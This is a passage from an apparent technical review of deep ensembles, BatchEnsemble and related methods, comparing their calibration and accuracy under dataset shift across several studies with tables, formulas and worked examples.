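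They also report that rescaling the ensemble helped with OOD inputs, increasing the difference in median entropy between CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar ones from 0.359 to 0.521. This is weaker evidence than an AUROC would be, because changing the temperature can widen the gap between two groups of entropies without making it easier to tell which group an image belongs to.

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, by Yeming Wen and colleagues, describes the same interaction. Mixup and ensemble averaging each lower confidence, and together they can lower it too far. Wen and colleagues propose CAMixup, which applies mixup during training only to categories on which the model is still overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery call it promising. Temperature scaling is easier to add to an existing ensemble because it needs no retraining.

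### Many members in one set of weights

Rescaling an ensemble costs almost nothing, but training and running the ensemble is still expensive. BatchEnsemble, which Wen and two colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps one full set of weights and gives each member only a few numbers of its own. If *W* is the shared table of weights in a layer, with *m* rows and *n* columns, member *i* uses

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

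where *r<sub>i</sub>* is a list of *m* numbers, *s<sub>i</sub>* is a list of *n* numbers, and the circle means multiplying matching entries. In other words, the member multiplies each input to the layer by one private number and each output by another:

$$W_i x = r_i \circ \bigl(W(s_i \circ x)\bigr)$$

The computer can therefore process all the members together in one pass. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights for this layer, but four BatchEnsemble members need only 266,240.

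The price is a restriction on how the members can differ. A member can strengthen or weaken a whole row or column of weights, but it can't change one weight alone. For any two rows and two columns, the ratio

$$\frac{w_{11}w_{22}}{w_{12}w_{21}}$$

is the same for every member, as long as none of the weights is zero, because all the private numbers cancel. Separately trained networks have no such constraint.

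Multi-input multi-output (MIMO) networks also share weights between ensemble members. With three members, the network takes three images at once and gives three predictions. During training, the three images are unrelated, and each prediction has to match the label of its own image. The other two images don't help predict that label, so the network learns to process the three mostly separately, in effect as three smaller networks inside one. To classify a new image, the engineer feeds it into all three inputs and averages the predictions. This takes a single pass, and only the first and last layers need to grow. Training directly pushes the members to differ, which it doesn't do in BatchEnsemble, but the members have to divide the capacity of one network between them.

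Distillation goes further and replaces a finished ensemble with one ordinary network. The new network, the student, trains to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities *p̄<sub>k</sub>* by minimizing

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log s_k$$

where *s<sub>k</sub>* is the student's own probability for category *k*. As with any NLL, the minimum is at *s<sub>k</sub>* = *p̄<sub>k</sub>*.

A student trained on the ensemble's average prediction doesn't learn how much the members disagreed. It learns 50% whether two members both predict 50% or one predicts 99% and the other 1%, although only the second case suggests epistemic uncertainty. Some versions preserve the difference by giving the student a separate output for each member. Shift is a further problem because the student is trained to match the ensemble only on the inputs used for distillation. These are often the original training images,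 on which the members mostly agree, so the student won't necessarily become less certain on a blurred image where the members would have disagreed. Ashukha and colleagues left distillation out of their comparison, so their count of equivalent networks doesn't cover it.

### BatchEnsemble on corrupted photographs

Two studies from 2026 tested whether BatchEnsemble's members differ enough to be useful, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images and on images with the most severe corruption. Dropout used four passes, and both kinds of ensemble had four members. Disagreement in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy added by averaging the predictions.

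| | ECE, clean | Accuracy, severity 5 | ECE, severity 5 | NLL, severity 5 | Disagreement, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 2.545 | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 2.054 | 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 2.357 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 1.682 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble behaved almost the same as a single network. Its members disagreed with each other roughly 20 times less than those of the deep ensemble, and its NLL on the corrupted images was worse than 2.303, the score of a uniform guess. On house numbers, its AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.893 for a single network and 0.924 for the deep ensemble.

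The deep ensemble was the best calibrated method at both levels, but its ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.206 at the highest severity, where its confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. With an error that large, the ensemble was not well calibrated, and being better than the other methods doesn't make its probabilities safe to use.

BatchEnsemble didn't save much training time here either. It had 11.22 million parameters, compared with the deep ensemble's 44.71 million, but took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network. This was because Zamyatin and colleagues trained every member on every image. A faster version divides each batch among the members.

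In a further test on handwritten digits, the weights of the BatchEnsemble members pointed in almost the same direction and their top predictions almost never differed. Zamyatin and colleagues connect this to the restriction on the weights, and prove that the combinations of weights BatchEnsemble can reach are a vanishingly small part of those available to separate networks. The measurements are stronger evidence than the proof that the members are too similar, because a small set of weights can still contain networks with very different predictions.

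Wen and his colleagues reported better results for BatchEnsemble on images, but they used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that the larger networks produced much of the original gain, but they didn't repeat the experiment at that scale.

### BatchEnsemble on tables and time series

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) tested ten-member ensembles on seven datasets, including census records, California house prices and daily Melbourne temperatures. They conclude that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles and clearly beat dropout.

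Blørstad and colleagues created a shift in the five tabular datasets by picking the two most influential numerical features and removing from training every case with a value in the top or bottom 2.5% of either one. These cases went into the test set. They are shifted inputs, though the researchers call them out-of-distribution.

On the shifted California data, with prices scaled from 0 to 1, the typical error of BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble rose from about 0.10 to 0.18. For dropout and the single network, it rose to 0.54. The deep ensemble had the best NLL, with BatchEnsemble close behind. On the shifted census records, BatchEnsemble was best on every measure of uncertainty. It also had the best NLL on both time series.

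Many of the other comparisons ended in ties, which are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. Blørstad and colleagues counted two methods as tied when their error margins over five runs overlapped, and some test sets were tiny. The breast cancer dataset has 569 patients, with about 114 in the test set. Roelofs and colleagues estimate that ECE can't reliably detect calibration errors below ten percentage points with so few cases.

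### Why the two studies disagree

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks cause the problem because they reuse the same weights across the whole image, which leaves BatchEnsemble fewer ways to make its members differ. They admit that this doesn't explain the digits experiment, which used a network without convolutions.

The size of the networks may be a better explanation. For the census data, a single network had 4,610 parameters and BatchEnsemble had 7,584, so the members' private parameters made up 39% of the total. The share was about 0.4% in the ResNet and, judging by the layer sizes, roughly 7% in the small network for handwritten digits, which is still much closer to the ResNet. With such a small share of private parameters, members have little room to differ from one another. Consistent with this, Blørstad and colleagues found that a ten-layer network did significantly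 worse when fewer than eight of its layers had private parameters.

The shifts were also much milder in the tabular study. By its formula, about half of each shifted test set consisted of ordinary cases. BatchEnsemble could match the deep ensemble on the shifted classification data because even the deep ensemble's members hardly disagreed there (their divergence was between 0.009 and 0.031, compared with 0.176 on the corrupted photographs). On the shifted house prices, the deep ensemble's members disagreed strongly, and the variance between BatchEnsemble's members was about a fifth as large (0.073 against 0.386). The smaller spread wasn't obviously a drawback, since the deep ensemble's total variance was about 13 times its squared error.

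Third, the two studies initialized the private numbers differently. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a bell curve centred on 1, so nearly all were positive and each member started as a slight variation of the shared network. Blørstad and colleagues set them randomly to plus or minus 1, which gives any two members opposite signs on about half of their weights. This could easily make the members more diverse, but neither study compared the two methods on the same data.

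## From 2021: newer architectures and larger single networks

Most of the networks in the early experiments were small, and nearly all the image classifiers were convolutional. By 2021 the best image classifiers were much larger, many had trained on millions of extra photographs, and some used no convolutions. Minderer and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 classifiers, old and new. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether one larger network could do everything an ensemble does.

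### 180 classifiers from 16 families

A family here is one design in several sizes. Minderer and colleagues describe seven of the 16 families in detail.

| Family | Design | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers, no convolutions | Large labelled image collections |
| ViT (vision transformer) | Transformer, a design first used for language | Large labelled image collections |
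| BiT | ResNet | Large labelled image collections |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Variant of the ResNet | Social media images, with hashtags as labels |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels |
| CLIP | Image and text networks trained together | Images with accompanying text |
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | None |

Most of these networks were trained first on a large general collection (pretraining) and then on ImageNet (fine-tuning). CLIP skipped fine-tuning and classified photographs by matching them to the names of the ImageNet categories.

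The tests covered ordinary ImageNet photographs, the corrupted versions in ImageNet-C and three newer collections. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs gathered by closely following the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet categories. Researchers chose images for ImageNet-A that people can classify but that are hard for a 50-layer ResNet, so this collection probably makes ResNets look worse than other designs.

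Minderer and colleagues fitted a temperature for each classifier on a fifth of the ordinary validation images and compared results with and without it. Temperature scaling revealed consistent differences between families. At the same accuracy, ViT was better calibrated than BiT, and BiT was better calibrated than SimCLR. In every family except ResNeXt-WSL, larger versions were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Larger versions of ResNeXt-WSL were both more accurate and better calibrated.

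### Larger networks hold up better under shift

Error and ECE generally rose as the corruption became more severe, but ECE rose more slowly for MLP-Mixer and ViT than for the other families, with or without temperature scaling. The effect of size also reversed on heavily corrupted images, where the larger versions in most families were better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling.

One likely reason is that larger networks lose less accuracy under shift, so their confidence doesn't have to fall as far to match it. Suppose confidence equals accuracy before the shift, then falls half as far. A small network that drops from 75% to 45% accuracy then has an average confidence of 60%, which is 15 points too high. A large one that drops from 85% to 65% has an average confidence of 75%, which is only 10 points too high.

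ECE is biased upward for less accurate classifiers, which slightly exaggerates this pattern, but with about 400 photographs in each bin, chance adds only about 0.01 to 0.02 to ECE. Comparing the families on NLL and the Brier score also gave much the same result.

### Pretraining data and architecture

To find out why some families did better, Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data made the networks more accurate, but after temperature scaling, a 50-layer network had nearly the same ECE on ordinary images at all three dataset sizes (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). The ECE of a larger, 101-layer network varied more (0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236), but also without a trend. Since chance contributes around 0.01 to ECE at this accuracy, a network with an ECE of 0.018 has little room for improvement.

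Longer pretraining made BiT more accurate but worse calibrated, so it did not make BiT behave like ViT. Minderer and colleagues found that neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explains the differences between network families, and they suspect that architecture matters, particularly whether a network uses convolutions. But the families also differed in how they were trained, and the study did not include a ViT and a ResNet trained identically to isolate the effect of architecture.

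More pretraining data does seem to help under shift. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks with 3 million to 600 million parameters and tested them on a visual style they had not trained on. In one task, the networks learned seven categories from cartoons, photographs and sketches, then classified artworks. ECE on the new style fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and it also fell with more pretraining data.

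Both studies found that larger networks do better under shift. The ECEs that stayed flat with more pretraining data in 2021 were measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which the fine-tuning data already represent well. Extra pretraining may matter more for a style that fine-tuning left out. The studies disagree about MLP-Mixer, which was among the best-calibrated families in 2021. Naganuma and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer and VGG, an older convolutional design, were exceptions to the rule that larger networks do better. This weakens the case that dropping convolutions is enough to improve calibration.

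### Whether calibration on ordinary images predicts calibration under shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on ordinary data did not carry over to shifted data. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that the classifiers that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also best calibrated on a range of shifted images. The 2019 study compared methods applied to one architecture per dataset, while the 2021 study compared architectures, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

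Suppose two networks are right 80% of the time on ordinary photographs, and temperature scaling has set their average confidence to 80%, so that they have the same ECE. On blurred photographs, the average confidence of both falls to 75%, but the first is right 60% of the time and the second 70%, so the first is overconfident by 15 points and the second by 5. Temperature scaling can remove nearly all of the calibration error on ordinary images without changing what a network has learned about blurred ones. When methods differ mainly in how they adjust confidence, as several did in 2019, their ECE on ordinary images is therefore a poor indicator of their calibration under shift. Architectures differ in what they learn, which can affect calibration on both ordinary and shifted images.

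The 2021 finding is also partly about accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found that classifiers that were Pareto-optimal on ImageNet, meaning that no other classifier was both more accurate and better calibrated, remained so on the shifted collections. Accuracy on ordinary images is a good predictor of accuracy on shifted ones, and accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on the shifted images.

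ECE alone on the original test images predicts much less about ECE under shift, even across architectures. Abe and colleagues measured both for single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found little correlation. Their ImageNet networks came mostly from a 2020 collection, so they largely represent the older generation.

The newest networks can have a poor ECE on ordinary images and a good one on shifted images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that traditional networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as shifts became more severe. Current networks were typically underconfident on ordinary images and became better calibrated or slightly overconfident under shift. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, stayed underconfident even under severe shifts. Shift can improve an underconfident network's calibration because accuracy falls more than confidence, which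 narrows the gap between them. Averaging several such networks would make the predictions on ordinary images still more underconfident, so there is less room for the correction that ensembles provided in 2019.

An engineer choosing between architectures can therefore treat high accuracy and good calibration on ordinary data as some evidence that a network will be well calibrated under shift. A lower ECE is much weaker evidence if it comes from adjusting the network's temperature.

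### Two sources of an ensemble's uncertainty

An ensemble can be uncertain because its members are uncertain or because they disagree. To separate the two, Abe and colleagues measure uncertainty with

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

This is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the predictive distribution differ. It is 0 when one category has all the probability and 1 − 1/*K* when it is spread evenly across all *K* categories.

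Write *p<sub>mk</sub>* for the probability that member *m* gives to category *k*, and *p̄<sub>k</sub>* for the average over the *M* members. Subtracting the members' average uncertainty from the ensemble's gives

$$U(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{mk}^2 - \bar p_k^2\right)$$

For each category, the bracket contains the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is the variance of the members' probabilities. Therefore

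$$\underbrace{U(\bar p)}_{\text{ensemble uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_{mk}-\bar p_k)^2}_{\text{diversity}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}$$

Suppose one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.5, 0.5). Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble predicts (0.7, 0.3), with an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 is the members' diversity. Each member's probability for each class is 0.2 from the ensemble's, and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Diversity also determines how much averaging improves the Brier score. Entropy splits the same way, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the diversity term.

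The two parts of the formula need not rise and fall together. Two members that are certain of opposite answers have an average uncertainty of 0 and a diversity of 0.5, while two members that both predict (0.5, 0.5) have an average uncertainty of 0.5 and a diversity of 0.

### Diversity on ordinary and shifted images

If ensembles cope with shift because their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, the members should disagree more about a shifted image than about an ordinary one, even when their average uncertainty is the same for both.

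Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. Their shifted images came from ImageNetV2, the corrupted benchmarks, CIFAR-10.1 (a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set) and CINIC-10, which has CIFAR-10's ten categories but takes its pictures from ImageNet. They call these images out-of-distribution, though all have known labels.

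Overall, diversity was higher on the shifted images, as earlier studies had found. But at any given level of average member uncertainty, diversity was about the same on ordinary and shifted images, differing by around 1% in the main examples. Overall diversity was higher under shift because the individual members were uncertain about more of the images.

One exception was an ensemble of 169-layer DenseNets, which had considerably more diversity under severe Gaussian noise than expected from its members' uncertainty. Such exceptions varied by network and corruption, and Abe and colleagues give more weight to the results on re-collected photographs, which were more consistent. However, the ensembles of 2019 had their clearest advantage under severe corruption.

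If an image with an average member uncertainty of 0.34 typically has a diversity of 0.08 whether or not it is shifted, the ensemble's total uncertainty can largely be predicted from that of its members. A single network's uncertainty, suitably rescaled, would then be about as useful for detecting shift. This holds only on average, because diversity varies between images with the same average member uncertainty. Every test image also had a correct label, so disagreement might still help to spot house numbers among CIFAR-10 images.

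The result casts doubt on the common practice of treating diversity as epistemic uncertainty and average member uncertainty as aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher on unfamiliar inputs even when aleatoric uncertainty is the same, and Abe and colleagues show that this holds for a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model. They fitted the model to 25 points between 0 and 5 and examined its predictions between −5 and 0. At the same level of noise, its uncertainty about the underlying curve was much higher outside the training range than inside it. They advise caution when using ensembles to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, for example when deciding which new data to collect.

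### One wide network against four narrow ones

Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with a single network of the same depth and four times the width. The two were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 (94.3% each) and on CIFAR-10.1 (86.1% and 86.3%), and their Brier scores also matched.

The ensemble and the wide network also improved on the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much each model improved on the Brier score of one small ResNet. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. They were as similar as the improvements from two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks would be. Because diversity equals the gain in Brier score from averaging, Abe and colleagues interpret diversity as an estimate of how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

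A second comparison used different networks and CINIC-10. The table gives the accuracies, including those of two further models that served as controls.

| | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 11-layer VGGs | 93.4% | 67.9% |
| Ensemble of GoogLeNets | 93.7% | 69.1% |
| One ResNet, twice the width | 93.9% | 68.6% |
| One ResNet, four times the width | 94.3% | 68.8% |

The two ensembles and the two single networks all lost about 25 percentage points, and the small differences among them favor neither group.

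But the single network that matched the four ResNets was about four times as large as all of them together, because making every layer four times as wide multiplies the parameters by about 16, while training four networks multiplies them by four. The network with twice the width was closer in size to the ensemble and reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below the ensemble's 94.3%.

### Effective robustness

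A classifier can do well on shifted images simply because it is a better classifier. To separate this from any special resistance to shift, Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness in 2020. Researchers plot many single networks by their accuracy on ordinary and shifted images. The points usually fall close to a line, which gives the expected shifted accuracy *β*(*a*) for any ordinary accuracy *a*. Effective robustness is the amount by which a classifier exceeds it:

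$$\rho = a_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(a_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Suppose that single networks with 90% accuracy on ordinary images typically get 75% on shifted ones, and that those with 94% typically get 83%. If an ensemble of the weaker networks gets 94% and 83%, it beats its members by eight points under shift, but its effective robustness is zero because 83% is typical of single networks with the same ordinary accuracy.

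Abe and colleagues drew the lines using 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 existing ImageNet networks, along with the networks they had trained themselves. The ensembles fell on the same lines as the single networks. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, straight lines explained over 99% of the variation in error for each group, and the slopes were almost equal (0.105 for single networks and 0.101 for ensembles). Ensembles that mixed architectures also stayed on the line, as did Monte Carlo dropout and multi-input multi-output networks. Under the strongest corruptions, single networks no longer followed a clear line, but the ensembles still overlapped with them.

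Abe and colleagues extended the idea from accuracy to NLL and the Brier score, and again found no visible advantage for ensembles. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is harder to check because the appendix prints identical statistics for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so at least one of those tables must be wrong.

The evidence on calibration is the weakest part of the case. ECE on ordinary images barely predicted ECE on shifted ones, so there was no line from which to measure effective robustness. Abe and colleagues therefore used the square root of the squared calibration error, which is closely related to the reliability part of the Brier score. For CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 this gave a reasonable line, and the ensembles lay on it. For ImageNet, the networks formed two clusters and a straight line explained only about 11% of the variation, so the lack of a visible advantage for ensembles there is weak evidence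 that they have none. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles did have somewhat better ECEs than single networks with similar ECEs on ordinary images.

### Why the 2019 control gave a different answer

Ovadia and colleagues had also tested whether a larger network could replace an ensemble. They doubled the filters in their CIFAR-10 network, keeping the design and training method the same, and it didn't help. Abe and colleagues looked for a single network, of any size, that was as good as an ensemble on ordinary images, and then compared the two under shift.

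Both results can be correct. Doubling the filters made the 2019 network no more accurate on moderately or heavily corrupted images. If it was no more accurate on ordinary images either, its effective robustness was unchanged, and there was no reason to expect better results under shift. In 2022, the wide network was much more accurate than a single small one, and its performance under shift improved accordingly. The 2019 control shows that extra parameters may not help, and the 2022 comparison shows that an ensemble has little advantage over a larger network whose extra parameters do improve its accuracy.

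The studies also used different shifts. The 2019 control used computer-generated corruptions of increasing severity, while the 2022 per-image comparison used re-collected photographs and pictures from another source, which are milder than the worst corruptions. Neither study directly compared the ECE of an ensemble with that of an equally accurate single network on severely corrupted images. The overlapping clouds of points in the 2022 appendix come closest to this comparison.

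### Making the members disagree more

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether forcing members to disagree improves an ensemble, as it should if disagreement is what makes ensembles work. They trained the members of each of nearly 600 ensembles together, adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized diversity. Rewarding diversity improved ensembles of small networks, such as eight-layer ResNets, but harmed ensembles of 18-layer ResNets. Penalizing diversity usually did not harm ensembles of the larger networks.

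The harm comes mainly from inputs that the members already classify correctly with high confidence. Large networks classify most inputs this way. Suppose two members each give the correct answer a probability of 0.99. Neither probability can rise much, so the members can become more diverse only if one gets worse. If one probability drops to 0.79, the ensemble's probability falls to 0.89 and its NLL on that input rises from 0.010 to 0.117.

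They also built over 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing architectures improved performance slightly without making the members worse. Using stronger members improved performance far more, even though they disagreed less. An ensemble still outperforms its average member because its members differ, as Jensen's inequality requires, but increasing diversity for its own sake is a poor way to build a better ensemble.

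*When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) relates the gain in accuracy from ensembling to the disagreement-error ratio, which is how often two members disagree divided by how often a member is wrong. If members are wrong on 20% of images and two of them disagree on 10%, the ratio is 0.5. The share of errors that an ensemble removes has upper and lower bounds that increase linearly with this ratio, provided the members meet a mild condition that rules out unusual cases. In the experiments, the gain dropped sharply once the members fitted their training data perfectly, as large networks often do. This fits the finding that strong networks gain less from ensembling, although the paper's result concerns accuracy and not calibration.

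### When averaging equals enlarging

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of the claim for a simpler kind of model. Cunningham and Pleiss are also authors of both studies by Abe and colleagues. The model predicts a number from *D* random features of the input:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\phi(\omega_i, x)\,\theta_i$$

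Training adjusts only the *θ<sub>i</sub>* and leaves the random numbers *ω<sub>i</sub>* fixed, which is like training only the last layer of a network. When there are more features than training examples, many settings of the *θ<sub>i</sub>* fit every example exactly, and training finds the smallest one.

Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same prediction at every input as one model with infinitely many features, so the two also agree under any dataset shift. With a small penalty on large parameters, the difference between their predictions grows at most in proportion to the penalty. The result does not hold when the models have fewer features than training examples, as in classical ensembles of simple models.

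For finite models, an ensemble of five models with 200 random features each should have a similar error to a single model with 1,000. The randomness of the features makes both predictions vary around the same average. Compared with one 200-feature model, averaging five independent ones divides the variance by five, and using five times as many features in a single model divides it by roughly five.

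The theorem also gives disagreement an exact meaning. Since the average model equals the infinitely large one, *h*<sub>∞</sub>, the variance between members at an input is

$$\text{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(h(x)-h_\infty(x)\bigr)^2\right]$$

The ensemble's variance measures how far a model of the current size typically is from an infinitely large one, which matches the 2022 finding that diversity predicts the benefit of a larger network. If the features are Gaussian, the variance is also proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, so it is a legitimate measure of epistemic uncertainty. With the features that ReLU networks use, the variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

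Dern and colleagues acknowledge that models with random features cannot fully explain real networks, which learn their features during training. They also tested small three-layer networks on predicting California house prices, a much easier task than classifying corrupted photographs. Ensembles had about the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

### Ensembles at equal compute

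A single network that matches an ensemble may still need more computation. The wide ResNet in the 2022 comparison needed roughly 16 times as many arithmetic operations per image as one small ResNet, while the ensemble it matched needed four times as many.

*When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) had compared ensembles with single networks directly. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles could be more accurate than even carefully optimized single networks while using fewer operations. The advantage grew with model size.

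The advantage of ensembles disappears when the compute budget is small. In *Wisdom of Committees* (2020), ensembles used compute more efficiently than the largest ResNets and EfficientNets on ImageNet, and training an ensemble often took much less compute than training an equally accurate single network. At low budgets, however, single networks did better, and an ensemble needed more operations than the small network MobileNetV2 to reach a similar accuracy. A possible explanation is that large networks err mostly because of random variation between training runs, which averaging reduces. The errors of small networks may come more from the networks being too simple, which averaging does not fix.

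Abe and colleagues accept this case for ensembles. They describe averaging as a reliable way to improve a network on both ordinary and shifted data, and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. But they dispute the belief that ensembles have special protection against shift.

More recent evidence suggests that enlarging one network may not always be able to replace averaging several, even with unlimited computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trains language models on a fixed amount of text and compares making one model ever larger with adding more models of a fixed size. Curves fitted to the results predict that the loss would level off lower for the ensembles. In the random-feature theory, without regularization, both approaches would level off at the same loss. That theory may not apply to language models, partly because they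 learn their features.

Those language-model ensembles average logits instead of probabilities, which makes their predictions more confident when members disagree. Their lower loss is therefore not evidence that a standard deep ensemble of language models would be better calibrated under shift.

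## From 2021: natural shifts and pretrained image models

Until 2021, most evidence for deep ensembles under dataset shift came from artificially corrupted images. Such corruptions leave out much of what changes between hospitals, such as how common a disease is, and results on them do not always hold under natural shifts.

Batch normalization normally standardizes the values inside a network with averages from the training data. In 2020, Nado and colleagues recalculated those averages from unlabelled test images. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, report that this made networks more accurate on corrupted ImageNet photographs but less accurate on the newly collected ones of ImageNetV2. The reason may be that a corruption such as fog moves the values inside the network in much the same direction for every image, so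 new averages cancel part of the change. New photographs probably don't differ from the old ones so uniformly.

### Hospitals, camera traps and weather stations

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets with natural shifts. In one, networks learn to recognize tumour tissue on slides from three hospitals and then classify slides from other hospitals, where the staining differs. In another, they identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras at new locations. *Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) covers weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle motion prediction. Its weather test set comes from stations and time periods absent from the training data.

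Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021) built two medical tests in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. In one, they trained networks on retinal photographs of American patients and tested them on photographs of Indian patients. In the other, they trained networks on cases no worse than moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. The scoring imitates clinical use by referring the classifier's most uncertain cases to a doctor and measuring its accuracy on the rest. They compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout and several kinds of variational inference. No method was best on every test, so ensembles lacked the clear lead they had on corrupted photographs in 2019.

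Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison on WILDS tasks in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*. According to Roschewitz and colleagues' summary, ensembling improved robustness under shift more than any single Bayesian method did. Seligmann and colleagues also combined the two approaches by averaging several networks, each with its own approximate posterior, which generally improved accuracy and calibration.

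When Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained language networks, variational inference in the last layer gave the best accuracy and SWAG gave the best calibration, so ensembles led on neither measure. This is probably because the ensemble members all started from the same pretrained weights and moved only a short way from them, which gave them little chance to become different classifiers.

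*Plex* (Tran and colleagues, 2022) tried to get the benefit of an ensemble from one large pretrained network. It combined BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, with a last layer designed to express uncertainty. The largest networks had about a billion parameters. Tran and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods across 40 datasets of images and text, but later doubts about BatchEnsemble make it less clear which component helped.

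### Eight tasks and 420 networks

In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration on eight image classification tasks, all with natural shifts.

| Task | Training images | Shifted images | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | Some subtypes of each category | Other subtypes | 17 |
| Objects (Entity30) | Some subtypes of each category | Other subtypes | 30 |
| Tumour tissue | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals | 2 |
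| Chest X-rays | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection | 2 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | United States | France and India | 5 |
| Breast density | One mammography scanner | Mostly other scanners | 4 |
| Wild animals | Camera traps | Camera traps in new places | 182 |
| Objects (DomainNet) | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings, sketches | 345 |

For each task they trained six architectures from random starts and fine-tuned four pretrained networks, or five for the medical tasks. The pretrained networks included CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from images without category labels. They used five loss functions with every network, which gives 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned, matching the 420 they report. Each combination of task, network and loss function therefore seems to have been trained only once. If so, the study can't show how much the results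 vary between runs.

Two of the loss functions deliberately discourage confidence. Label smoothing replaces the correct label *y* with

$$\tilde y = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

where *C* is the number of categories and *λ* was 0.05. With two categories, the network trains towards 97.5% instead of 100%. Entropy regularization adds a reward for spreading the probability more evenly. Among networks trained from scratch and left without post-hoc calibration, those trained with both had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, Living17 and Entity30, it was half that of ordinary training. After post-hoc calibration, no loss function consistently beat the ordinary one, so an engineer who plans to recalibrate anyway has little reason to change the training.

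Fine-tuned networks were consistently better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, even when only the latter had a calibrator designed for shift. The gap was clearest in the Brier score, which also reflects the fine-tuned networks' higher accuracy. After also testing the effect of network size, Roschewitz and colleagues credited the pretraining itself. But some of these shifts may be smaller for the pretrained networks. CLIP was trained on images from across the internet, including many drawings and clip art, so a sketch of a chair resembles some of its training images.

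### Unrelated images in the calibration set

The most surprising result for single networks came from adding pictures of textures to the images used for post-hoc calibration. No label in any of the eight tasks is correct for a texture, so these pictures are OOD inputs in the narrow sense. Roschewitz and colleagues gave each texture a target with equal probability for every category, added about one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images, and then fitted the temperature as usual.

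A small calculation shows what this does. Suppose a classifier with two categories always has a confidence of 98.2% and is right on 95% of familiar images. Ordinary temperature scaling lowers its confidence to 95%. If it is just as confident about the textures, the best temperature with textures included gives a confidence of

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5}{1.1} \approx 0.91$$

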